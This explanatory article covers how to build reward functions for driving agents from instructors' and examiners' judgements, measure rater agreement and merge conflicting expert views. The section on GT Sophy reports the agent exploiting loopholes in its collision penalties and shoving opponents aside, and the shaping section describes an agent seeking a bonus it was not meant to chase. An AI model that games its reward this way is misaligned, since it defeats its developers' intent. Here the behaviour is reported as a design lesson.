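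*A comparative analysis of Fuzzy AHP and Fuzzy VIKOR methods* (Mehrparvar, Majak and Karjust, 2024) applies a version of the procedure to a self-driving shuttle at Tallinn University of Technology. Six experts compared seven sources of risk, including sensors, cybersecurity and weather. The researchers turned each answer into a range, to allow for vagueness, before calculating the weights. Sensors received the highest weight, 0.24, and the mission computer the lowest, 0.09. The paper reports no consistency ratio. The weights suggest which parts of the shuttle need attention, but the paper does not propose training a policy on them.

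Using such numbers in a reward function would be a mistake even if the experts were perfectly consistent, because "importance" has no units. With the instructor's weights and delay in seconds, the penalty is 0.73 for squeezing past, 0.34 for crossing and 1.62 for waiting, so the car crosses. If a programmer records the delay in minutes, the penalty for waiting falls to 0.03 and the car waits, even though the instructor's answers are the same.

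The developer can avoid this by asking about specific amounts, for example how long the car should wait to avoid being 0.8 metres over the line for 2.25 seconds. If the instructor says 40 seconds, each metre-second over the line needs about 22 times the weight of a second's delay. Some experts will refuse to name a time because they think the car should never break the law to save time. The developer can then make the line a constraint or rank it above delay. The right ratio also depends on the situation. The first ten seconds behind a cyclist may matter less than the tenth minute, and crossing the line before a blind bend is worse than crossing it on a straight road.

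### Priorities inside a weighted sum

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally take a single number as the reward, so researchers who start from a rulebook often turn it back into a sum. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) does this for a German rule much like Rule 129. Drivers may not normally cross a solid line unless something blocks their lane. The team built 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an object in the car's way on an 80-metre route.

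Their agent lost reward if its planned trajectory hit something, left the lane or left the road. As the car approached the object, the program cut the penalties for leaving the lane and the road to a tenth but kept the collision penalty the same. In the cyclist example, this would cut the line's weight from 2 to 0.2 when the rider is slow enough for the exception and the road is clear. Crossing would then have a penalty of 0.36 and be the option with the lowest penalty under all three sets of weights.

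The reduced penalties had no clear effect on agents that controlled steering and acceleration directly. An agent that chose among ready-made trajectories did much better, and reducing the penalties improved its results further. Most of its remaining failures came from returning to its own lane too early.

The agent could not decide whether to cross the line at all, which is the harder part of the cyclist problem. Its ready-made trajectories differed only in how far they moved the car sideways, so it could not choose to wait, and the simulator indicated when an exception applied. The penalty reduction also went further than the law, because it covered leaving the road as well as crossing the line.

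*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) derives fixed weights from the ranks. It scales the main driving terms to a common range and gives each level a quarter of the weight of the level above. Progress has a weight of 1, driving style (such as staying near the lane's centre) 0.25, and comfort 0.0625. A crash ends the drive and brings a penalty of between 25 and 50, depending on the speed. Rulebooks often put progress last, but the paper ranks it higher because an agent with too little reward for moving may learn to stand still.

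The scheme ranks traffic rules above progress, but its reward values do not guarantee that ranking. Breaking a rule subtracts 1 from the reward per time step, and a step at full speed adds as much as 1. A car that breaks a rule for one step can therefore offset the penalty in the next.

The main addition is a term for risk, with the same weight as progress. One part penalises the car for coming within a fixed distance of another road user or obstacle. The other depends on speeds and on the distance the vehicles would need to stop if both drivers did the worst thing possible. The team trained agents with and without this term and tested them at junctions without traffic lights. Adding the term reduced collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of drives in the lightest traffic and from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent in the heaviest. However, the agents with the term left the road in 7.3 per cent of drives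 in the lightest traffic and 12.8 per cent in the heaviest, presumably because they were steering away from other vehicles. The agents without it almost never left the road.

This is good evidence that warning an agent about risk before contact helps, although a car that crashes in a fifth of its drives is far from ready for the road. The comparison does not show that this elaborate term works better than a simple one based on time-to-collision, because the other agents had no risk term. A developer would also have to adapt the term for cyclists, because its fixed part uses a sideways clearance of 0.5 metres and would barely penalise passing a cyclist at 0.7 metres.

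### Penalties for unsporting driving

A reward function may need a lot of revision when the rules depend on human judgement, as happened with GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. In racing, officials called stewards decide who deserves a penalty after an incident. They accept some contact and consider the circumstances, including what happened to the cars afterwards. But the only information about contact that the agent received from the game was that two cars had touched.

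Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes attempts to turn the stewards' judgement into penalties. At first, the agent lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it, and it sometimes drove too timidly. When the developers made the penalty very large as an experiment, the agent pulled over, let everyone pass and then drove round alone. They then tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. They had too few labelled incidents to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on the incidents they had and on conversations with stewards. The agent found loopholes in every version. About a week before its first public race, it was pushing opponents out of the way, and the testers warned that it would be thrown out of the event.

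The final reward included a small penalty for any contact and further penalties for worse offences. The penalty for running into the back of another car was proportional to the square of the speed difference. The fastest track had an extra penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The penalty for any contact closed the loopholes but was small enough that the agent did not avoid its opponents altogether.

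*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives the full reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum. Besides the collision penalties, it includes terms for progress, passing, leaving the track, hitting walls and sliding tyres. Removing parts of the collision penalty made the agent, GT Sophy, more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsportsmanlike. GT Sophy's team lost to four leading human players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. On the last track of the rematch, GT Sophy's team still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

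Sony AI attributes the solution partly to the weights and partly to a more skilful agent and better training opponents. A retired competitive player helped the team choose critical race situations for practice. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars, while those trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers caused many collisions. The same penalty for a close pass could therefore produce different driving in simulators whose cyclists behave differently.

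This general design is still in use. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an agent that learns from a weighted sum of eight such terms.

### Rewarding a rule of thumb

Some of GT Sophy's reward terms are examples of reward shaping. Finishing order decides a race, but the agent also earned reward for each metre of progress and lost reward when its tyres slid. Instructors' heuristics can also be used for reward shaping, but this can go wrong.

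Suppose an instructor recommends a two-second gap, and the developer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every second the car keeps one. If the reward function also subtracts 0.3 for each second of delay, the car gains a net 0.2 for each second it follows a cyclist at that gap. It will stay there even when the road widens and it could pass legally with plenty of room, because it would earn no bonus on an empty road. The agent has learned to look for something to follow, although the instructor recommended the gap to avoid hitting the vehicle in front.

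Potential-based shaping prevents this. The developer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising it is, and rewards the change when the car moves from s to the next situation s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole drive, the potentials of the intermediate situations cancel out. If the final situation has a potential of zero, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

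Suppose a two-second gap behind a cyclist has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The car receives 0.99 when it reaches the gap, loses 0.01 for every step it stays there, and loses 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero, so the car gains nothing by lingering behind the cyclist. GT Sophy's passing reward follows a similar principle. The agent gained reward as it moved ahead of an opponent and lost as much if the opponent regained the ground, so it could gain little by passing the same car repeatedly.

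Because of this guarantee, a potential can't add a goal that the rest of the reward leaves out. If the other terms don't favour a two-second gap, the best policy won't keep one, however high a potential the developer assigns to it. The developer therefore has to decide whether a piece of advice is a hint for learning or a requirement. The 1.5-metre clearance for cyclists is official guidance, so it belongs in the reward itself, whereas advice to drop back before overtaking can serve as a potential.

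The usual argument for shaping is that agents may never learn without it. Trained with a progress reward and penalties, GT Sophy learned within a few hours to get round the track, and within a day or two it was faster than 95 per cent of the players in a reference group. An agent rewarded only for winning would have had to win a race by accident before it learned anything. Shaping matters most when practice is slow or expensive. Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play agents learned from sparse rewards, but their simulator was far faster than the PlayStations used to train GT Sophy, which ran in real time and together took more than nine days to simulate about five years of driving.

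Training also stops long before an agent has tried everything, so even potential-based shaping affects which policy the developer ends up with. Developers use it for this effect, though a misleading potential can slow learning instead of speeding it up.

### Rewards from raters and language models

A developer can adjust the reward terms in response to people's reactions rather than fixing them in advance. In one laboratory experiment, 124 university students controlled a pedestrian crossing a simple simulated road while a car controlled by a learned agent drove by. After each encounter, they rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to +3. The reward had separate terms for speed, closeness to the destination and smooth steering. Each rating changed the shape of the matching term, and the next car was controlled by one of 125 agents that the researchers had already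 trained, one for each combination of shapes.

Over the first ten encounters, the median rating for position and steering rose from −1.33 to −0.66. Ratings for speed began near the middle of the scale and did not change. Later encounters brought little further improvement. Ratings of a comparison car with a fixed reward stayed level from block to block, so the students had probably not just become more lenient. The adjusted cars were still rated on the unsafe side of the scale, while cars steered by a person had a median rating of 1.67.

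The choice of terms may have limited the result. The reward included a penalty for hitting the pedestrian but no term for the car's distance from them. A student who thought the car came too close could give it a low rating for position, but that changed the reward for getting nearer to the destination. The method only tunes terms that somebody has already chosen, so it can't add one that the raters find missing. The agents were also only partly trained, which may have limited the result too.

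A language model can propose new reward terms. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description of the goal and a list of what the game could measure. GPT-4o wrote several reward functions as code, each a weighted sum whose weights it also chose. After an agent had trained on each function, GPT-4.1, a model that can interpret images, compared the agents in pairs using video and driving data. The system used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the agents from these comparisons, and one of the researchers commented on the winner before GPT-4o wrote the next batch.

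Training is expensive, so from the second round the system discarded unpromising functions first. It checked how often each function agreed with the preferences collected so far:

alignment = (agreements − disagreements) / number of comparisons

A function that agrees with 16 comparisons out of 20 scores 0.6, while one that guesses at random scores about 0.

Ma and colleagues report that the system can produce agents competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward took experts a long time to design. However, the experiments used one car on one track, and GPT-4o may already have known the GT Sophy reward, which was published in 2022. The researchers had also made sure that the listed measurements were clearly named and commented. The two models are now old, so current ones may well write better rewards.

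For driving, deciding what the reward function should favour is harder than writing its code. Any capable model can write terms for clearance, crossing the line and delay, but the instruction "pass cyclists safely and legally" does not determine whether the penalty for a second's delay should be 0.1 or 0.3. In a system like this one, the model that compares the videos would in effect set that penalty each time it ranked a car that crossed the line above a car that waited. Driving examiners could make those comparisons instead, and would have 28 pairs of videos to watch in a round with eight agents.

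## How much experts disagree, and why

Two examiners who compare the same 28 pairs of videos will probably choose differently on a few. The developer needs to know how often this happens and why, because a choice made by a careless click looks the same in the data as one made from a firm belief that cars should never break the law.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of drives on which two people give the same verdict. Suppose two examiners each judge 100 drives:

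| | Second examiner passes | Second examiner fails |
|---|---|---|
| First examiner passes | 70 | 10 |
| First examiner fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 drives, so raw agreement is 0.80. But each examiner passes 80 per cent of the drives, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would then pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, which makes 0.68. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

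κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The low figure matters to a developer who wants to teach an agent what a bad drive looks like, because both examiners failed only ten of the 30 drives that at least one of them failed.

Kappa also depends on the mix of drives. If the examiners had both passed 40, both failed 40 and disagreed on the other 20, with each passing 10 of them, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.60. A developer therefore can't fairly compare kappas from two sets of drives with very different pass rates.

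Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the first example, the observed disagreement is 0.20. Two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 would differ with a probability of 0.322, so alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when there are several raters, some of them skip some drives, or some disagreements are worse than others. For instance, if examiners mark each pass as good, borderline or bad, the developer can count "good" against "bad" as a larger disagreement than "good" against "borderline".

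Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two measurements of the same thing. An examiner can judge the same recording twice, which shows how consistent the examiner is. A candidate can also take a driving test twice, but then both the driving and the judgement may change.

### What driving tests show

In late 1998, British learners who had booked a driving test volunteered to take a second one within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result. Baughan and Simpson (1999), in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*, reported initial findings from 20 test centres, and Baughan and Sexton, in *Driving Tests*, gave results for 366 candidates. Eighty passed both tests and 154 failed both, so 64 per cent got the same result twice. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.25 for these figures. Of the 137 candidates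 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second.

Baughan and Sexton attribute much of this inconsistency to the candidates. This matters because the examiners' verdicts would make poor training labels if the examiners had caused all of it. Baughan and Sexton say, without giving a figure, that two examiners who sit in the same car for a check nearly always agree on the outcome. Many learners take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. One serious fault is enough to fail, so the result for these learners depends heavily on luck.

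A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a candidate makes serious faults at random, with an average of λ per test. The probability of a test without one is e^(−λ), so even with perfect examiners, the probability of getting the same result twice is:

P(same result) = (e^(−λ))² + (1 − e^(−λ))²

A candidate who averages one serious fault in every two tests passes 61 per cent of the time and gets the same result twice only 52 per cent of the time. The chance of getting the same result twice rises to 83 per cent for a candidate who averages one serious fault in ten tests, and to 96 per cent for one who averages four per test. Allowing one serious fault would not remove this inconsistency, because other candidates would become borderline. Someone who averages two serious faults per test would get the same result twice only 52 per cent of the time.

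The model shows that borderline candidates could account for much of the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that they did. Baughan and Simpson also mention changes in events and conditions between tests as a possible cause. For example, a candidate may meet a slow cyclist on a narrow road in one test and an empty road in the next.

Studies in which two people judged the same drive are better evidence about examiners. In *Licence to drive* (2019), a Swedish thesis, supervising examiners accompanied 83 colleagues on 535 tests and reached the same verdict as their colleagues in 93 per cent of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on the pass rate. It would be 0.86 if both examiners passed half of the candidates and 0.61 if both passed nine out of ten.

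*A comparison of two methods of driver testing* (Fazakerley and Downing, 1980) describes a British study in which former state examiners sat in on 120 tests for advanced drivers and marked them as if they were learner tests. The two groups of examiners came from different organisations and used procedures that recorded faults differently, but they reached the same verdict in 103 cases, or 86 per cent. The length of the drive also made a large difference to the results. After 30 minutes, 83 per cent of drivers had made no serious or dangerous fault, but after 90 minutes that was true of only 52 per cent. A developer who shows experts short clips should therefore expect more passes than one who shows them whole journeys.

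Bjørnskau (2003) compared two examiners' evaluations of each candidate on a route in and around the Norwegian city of Moss, and found that the evaluations differed significantly. The examiner's gender and experience seemed to be the most important explanations. A statistically significant difference can still be small, and examiners who record different faults may reach the same verdict. But a developer who hires only veteran examiners may get different marks than newer examiners would give.

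The lowest figure, an inter-rater reliability of 0.28, comes from California's commercial licence test for lorry and bus drivers. It is a correlation rather than a kappa, so it measures how closely two examiners' scores rise and fall together. It can equal 1 even if one examiner always deducts ten points more than the other.

The correlation of 0.28 in *An Evaluation of California's Commercial Driver License Drive Test* (Clarke, 1995) comes from 65 drivers who each drove the same route twice, with a different examiner each time. The two examiners never rode together, because of worries about insurance and a lack of seats in some vehicles, so the 0.28 also reflects changes in the driving. Another 66 drivers took two routes with the same examiner, and their scores correlated at 0.51. This suggests that a change of examiner mattered more than a change of route, but with so few drivers the gap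 could easily be chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12). Clarke also had to leave out anyone whom an examiner had disqualified for a dangerous manoeuvre, and removing the worst drivers tends to lower a correlation.

California had planned to use this test as a benchmark for tests that employers give their own drivers. Clarke concluded that it was too unreliable for that and suggested refresher training for examiners. After the study, the state's motor vehicle department decided to adopt a format closer to the ESSEX Corporation's test, which concentrates on how drivers watch traffic, steer and control their speed. In ESSEX's study, the examiners' scores had correlated at 0.90 or higher.

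California's examiners agreed more on the state's ordinary car test, where both rode in the same car. In Shumaker's *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project* (1994), one examiner sat in the front and one in the back while 284 people drove. Their scores correlated at 0.69 and their pass-or-fail verdicts at 0.55. The analysis again left out disqualified drivers, which removed some stark disagreements but also many failures that both examiners would have spotted. The examiners had also just taken a refresher course and knew that their offices were part of a special project.

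Studies with two examiners in one car are the most relevant to a developer who collects verdicts on recorded drives, because every rater of a recording can watch the same drive. A developer who relied on the 64 per cent from Britain and the 0.28 from California would probably greatly underestimate how consistent experts are.

Examiners can agree with each other and still be wrong. Baughan and Sexton also compared the less serious faults in the test records of nearly 30,000 new drivers with the accidents those drivers reported for their first six months. The number of faults was unrelated to the number of accidents among men and only weakly related among women. But people with many faults drove fewer miles and less often in the dark. After adjusting for this and for age, Baughan and Sexton found that drivers with more faults had more accidents. The examiners were apparently noticing something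 relevant to safety, but a fault count alone would be a poor predictor of who crashes.

### Labels for driving agents

People who label images for driving agents usually say what the car should do next instead of judging a finished drive. Tang, Cui and colleagues (September 2026) built the data set *CoLT-Drive* by using an image-editing model to insert 50 kinds of objects, from cyclists to fallen trees, into 29 road scenes. For 1,768 of the resulting images, three annotators independently listed every acceptable combination of a speed action, such as yielding or stopping, and a steering action, such as keeping to the lane or moving slightly left. The three lists were identical for 78.5 per cent of these images.

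That standard is strict because a single extra combination on one list counts as disagreement. Tang and colleagues therefore also calculated alpha using MASI, a distance between lists that allows for partial overlap. To calculate it, the number of combinations on both lists is divided by the number on at least one list. This share is multiplied by 1 if the lists are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 if they only overlap. The distance is 1 minus the result. If one annotator accepts only "slow down, keep lane" and another also accepts "slow down, nudge right", the share is 1/2 and the distance is 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

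| Inserted object | Lists not all identical | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| People and animals | 20.7% | 0.817 |
| Rigid objects, such as a fallen ladder | 18.7% | 0.815 |
| Road hazards, such as a pothole | 35.6% | 0.692 |
| Full blockages, such as a fallen tree | 16.6% | 0.783 |
| Harmless objects, such as a plastic bag | 16.3% | 0.771 |
| All images | 21.5% | 0.825 |

Experts disagreed most about road hazards. A fallen tree across the lane leaves few options, but a driver could reasonably respond to a pothole by slowing down and driving over it, steering round it, or stopping. Tang and colleagues regard these disagreements as genuine ambiguity.

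Annotators disagreed least often about harmless objects, but alpha for that category was the second lowest, presumably because similar answers suit most of those images, which makes chance agreement high. Alpha is higher for all the images together than for any single category because the full set includes objects that call for very different actions. Part of the overall alpha of 0.825 therefore reflects the annotators' ability to make easy distinctions, such as telling a plastic bag from a fallen tree.

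Experts judging ordinary traffic might well agree less. Tang and colleagues chose scenes in which a person could decide on the correct action, and they gave the annotators a shared guide. A template also provided suggested actions for each kind of object and position, and if the annotators saw these suggestions, their lists would have been more alike. The 1,768 images come from only 29 scenes, so one difference of opinion about potholes could appear dozens of times.

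The median agreement in the Reasonable Crowd's choices between drives was 84 per cent. Many projects have no such figure. According to *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (2010), researchers who classify the causes of road accidents rarely test or report whether coders agree.

### Disagreements that better questions can settle

Suppose one instructor passes a clip in which the car crosses the solid line to overtake a cyclist, and another fails it. Kappa or alpha can show that the two instructors often disagree, but not why.

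The second instructor may have looked away or pressed the wrong key. If two instructors hold identical views but each gives the wrong verdict on a random 5 per cent of clips, they will agree on only 90.5 per cent. Online participants may lapse more often, and in the experiment on how beliefs about the car affect preferences, more than two in five failed the attention checks. To detect lapses, the developer can show some clips twice, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember the first verdict, and add a few with an obvious answer, such as a collision. A rater who approves a collision wasn't paying attention, but one who changes their verdict on a 1.4-metre clearance may just find it a close call.

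In other cases, the raters don't have the same information. When the Swedish examiners compared notes at the end of the day, they most often suggested that their verdicts differed because one had sat in the front and the other in the back. A camera can cause the same problem if it shows the solid line but not the rider's elbow. The instructors may also have guessed different speeds for the cyclist, which matters because of the 10 mph limit in Rule 129. The developer can show them the measured speed and clearance and ask again. If the verdicts now match, the instructors had disagreed about the facts of the drive.

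Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. When a fallen tree blocks the road 30 metres ahead, one annotator may write "slow down" because that comes next, while another writes "stop" because the car will eventually have to. Tang and colleagues avoided this by defining the label as the immediate response. Moosavi, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2017), in *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns*, had a similar problem when they asked people to mark where one manoeuvre ended and the next began, because a driver slowing down in the middle of a turn could be marked as making one manoeuvre or two. They assigned each trajectory to two annotators and let them answer "maybe" in such cases.

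Specialists' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In the winter of 2021–22, Tennant, Stares and colleagues surveyed 80 people with a professional interest in self-driving vehicles, most of whom worked on developing them (*Driverless Futures?*, 2022). Thirty-six per cent agreed that the vehicles should keep to the formal rules of the road in all situations, and at most 45 per cent disagreed. Yet 57 per cent agreed that the vehicles should be allowed to break the rules in some situations. At least 12 per cent of respondents therefore accepted the second statement without rejecting the first, although the two contradict each other.

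A developer can check whether raters are interpreting the question differently by wording it in two ways, or by asking them to say in their own words what they were judging. A rater who always differs from the rest in the same direction is also a sign of this problem. For example, an instructor who fails every crossing of a solid line may be answering "Was this legal?" while the others answer "Was this safe?"

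Two instructors given the same facts and the same question may still predict different things. One thinks the rider will hold a straight line, and the other expects a swerve round a drain. The specialists in the survey were similarly divided about pedestrians. They were asked whether self-driving vehicles would cope with the varied ways people cross the road, and whether pedestrians would want to communicate with the vehicles as they do with human drivers. On both questions, between 35 and 45 per cent took each side. Tennant and colleagues think the split probably reflects how much was still unresolved at that early stage.

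To find out whether a disagreement is about predictions, the developer can stop the clip before the pass and ask each instructor how likely the rider is to swerve. Recordings of many cyclists in similar places can then show whose estimate was closer. The developer can also give all the instructors the same prediction by asking, "If the rider keeps a straight line, is this pass acceptable?" If they now agree, they differed only about what the rider would do.

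### Values and local custom

Some disagreements remain even when people accept the same facts and predictions. The survey included the statement that self-driving vehicles should be allowed to drive much closer to other vehicles if they can react more quickly than human drivers. Although the statement assumes faster reactions, the specialists were still divided, with 37 per cent rejecting it. Some of them may have been thinking of worn brakes or nervous drivers in front, so their answers may not reflect values alone. In parallel surveys of the public in Britain and the United States, 66 per cent rejected the statement.

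The public also took a stricter view of the law. Eighty per cent of the British respondents and 67 per cent of the Americans wanted self-driving vehicles to follow the formal rules in all situations, compared with 36 per cent of the specialists. A developer who asks colleagues whether the car may cross the line would therefore probably get a more permissive answer than the public would give. The exact percentages for the specialists deserve little weight, because the researchers already knew some of these people and found others through online forums, and almost 90 per cent of them were men.

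The survey followed 50 interviews with developers, researchers and other stakeholders, which Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) analyse in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews from the same research to examine the rules of the road. One computer scientist at a self-driving company wanted to know how to put all the unwritten rules into a form he could program. An interviewee at another company complained that the field had no "formal notion of what it means to be a good driver." The paper finds little agreement on what makes a good driver. It says that car culture has tended to associate good driving with an understanding of mechanics, and even an interest in racing, rather than with safety alone. An instructor who admires a brisk, precise pass and one who wants the rider to feel at ease may each be correctly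 applying their own idea of a good driver.

To help set weights, developers can ask instructors how long the car should wait before it crosses the line illegally. The same question can reveal a difference in values, provided the developer adds that the road is clear and the rider is steady. If one instructor names a time and the other refuses, showing them more clips is unlikely to help. A difference in values should also be fairly stable, so both instructors should give much the same answers a month later.

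Differences in local driving customs can look like differences in values. Under the Highway Code, British drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there. In practice, as Tennant, Neels and colleagues describe, drivers also flash to invite someone to go first or to make the car in front move aside, and in some countries they flash instead of using the horn. A British rater may therefore read a flash as an invitation, while an Italian reads it as a warning. American cities also have local customs, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green. In an earlier survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, 88 per cent agreed that the road has unwritten rules.

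Customs also differ between groups on the same road. Some cyclists bend rules because they feel the road was built for cars, and drivers object while excusing their own speeding. A panel of driving instructors who never cycle may therefore agree closely that a car overtook a cyclist acceptably when most cyclists would say it did not, and the developer could not detect this from kappa or alpha.

To detect disagreement caused by differences in custom, the developer can record where each rater learned to drive and how they usually travel, then check whether raters agree more within these groups than between them. The developer can also tell raters where a clip was filmed and see whether their judgments change. An instructor from Leeds who fails a Pittsburgh left may pass it after learning that other drivers at that junction expect it. If the instructor still fails it because it is illegal, the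 dispute is about whether custom can excuse breaking the law, which is again a question of values.

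## Merging judgements that conflict

Six instructors show how they would drive round a fallen branch on a wide, empty road. Three pass it 1.5 metres to the left and three 1.5 metres to the right. All six paths are safe, but their mean runs into the branch. So does their median, because with an even number of paths it lies halfway between the two middle ones. If a seventh instructor takes the left-hand path, the median moves to that path, but the mean is still only 21 centimetres from the middle of the branch.

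A developer can make this mistake without calculating an average. If training minimises the squared distance between the policy's path and the recorded ones, the best single path is their mean. Suppose that on the cyclist's road, half of the instructors stay behind a rider at 12 mph and half pass at 23 mph with the car 0.8 metres over the solid line. A car following the mean path and speed would travel at 17.5 mph, cross the line by 0.4 metres and leave the rider 1.1 metres of space. It would break the law and still pass too close, a combination that none of the instructors chose.

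Averaging experts' judgements works well when they estimate the same number, such as a stopping distance, and their errors partly cancel. It fails when the experts have picked different solutions or want different things.

### Majority votes

A vote always returns an option that somebody chose. It can also be more accurate than its voters. If n experts (an odd number) each judge correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability:

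P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

If five instructors judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority does worse than any one of them, at 32 per cent. Instructors who took the same course may share the same mistakes, and then extra votes add little.

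A vote can overrule the one person who knows the answer. In the interviews about a cyclist and a double yellow line, only one participant said the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that participant was the only one with a background in automated vehicle law.

The result can even depend on which question the developer puts to the vote. Take a rider at 9 mph, whom a car may pass across the solid line if crossing is necessary and the road is clear:

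| | Crossing necessary? | Road clear? | May the car cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructor B | Yes | No | No |
| Instructor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instructor applies Rule 129 correctly to what they saw. A developer who has the instructors vote on each of the two conditions will label the crossing legal, but one who has them vote on whether the crossing was legal will label it illegal. The instructors disagree about facts, so measuring the gap and the oncoming traffic would be better than either vote.

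### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method lets experts revise their answers before anyone merges them. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment with it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organiser sends them a summary of the answers, and they answer again. The group's final answer is a statistic such as the median of the last round's answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it.

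Suppose ten instructors estimate how far a cyclist may swerve to avoid a drain. Nine answer between 0.3 and 0.6 metres, and one answers 1.2. In the next round, the tenth instructor can explain that riders swerve further when the drain cover is wet, and the others can consider this without knowing who said it.

Anonymity is meant to prevent common problems of meetings. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) notes that the person who talks most has a strong influence on a group, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. In 1968, Dalkey ran ten experiments at RAND with university students, who worked in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people and gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions of the kind answered in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

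That advantage is modest, and it was found with students guessing almanac facts, which is quite different from examiners judging drives. Dalkey also found that the average error in the first round rose in proportion to the spread of the answers. This may be more useful to a developer, because a wide spread is a sign that the median may be far off.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that answers converged markedly in later rounds in most cases, but people can converge on a wrong answer. In the almanac experiments, how much people changed their answers depended on their distance from both the truth and the group's median, so some of the movement may have been conformity. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires and experiments.

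Convergence is most misleading when experts disagree about values. An instructor who thinks a car should never break the law to save time may learn that the median answer is 40 seconds, and then name a figure just to finish the exercise. The developer then has a consensus, though nobody has heard an argument for it. Keeping the first-round answers at least shows that the objection existed.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

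Cooke's classical model tests the experts before it merges their answers. The organiser adds about ten seed questions from the experts' field, whose true answers are known or will become known (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). An expert answers each question with a range, typically by giving three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of lying below the lowest value, a 50 per cent chance of lying below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance of lying below the highest.

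A seed question might be how many metres a certain car needed to brake to a stop from 30 mph on a wet test track. Instructor A answers 15, 19 and 28, and instructor B answers 17, 18 and 19. If the car took 21 metres, A's range covers the truth and B's does not. After ten such questions, the (invented) results are:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Instructor A | Instructor B |
|---|---|---|---|
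| Below the lowest value | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the middle and highest values | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Above the highest value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The model measures how far these counts are from the expected ones:

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2ND)

For each row, sᵢ is the observed share of true answers and pᵢ the expected share, and a row with no answers adds nothing. N is the number of seed questions, and χ² follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance. It is 0.83 for A and 0.06 for B.

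An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If B's information score is twice A's, the products are 0.83 for A and 0.12 for B, which give weights of 87 and 13 per cent. The organiser may also set a minimum calibration score and ignore any expert who falls below it.

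The developer can now merge answers to a question whose answer nobody knows, such as the probability that a rider swerves more than 0.7 metres. If A says 10 per cent and B says 2 per cent, equal weights give 6 per cent and Cooke's weights give 9 per cent. Mixing probabilities also avoids the accident with the branch, because a mixture of three drivers who go left and three who go right gives each side a probability of one half and the middle a probability of zero.

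However, with only ten test questions, a single answer can change an expert's weight a lot. If one of the three answers above B's range had fallen just inside it, B's weight would have been 37 per cent instead of 13. The test questions also have to resemble the real ones, because an instructor who knows stopping distances may know little about how cyclists behave.

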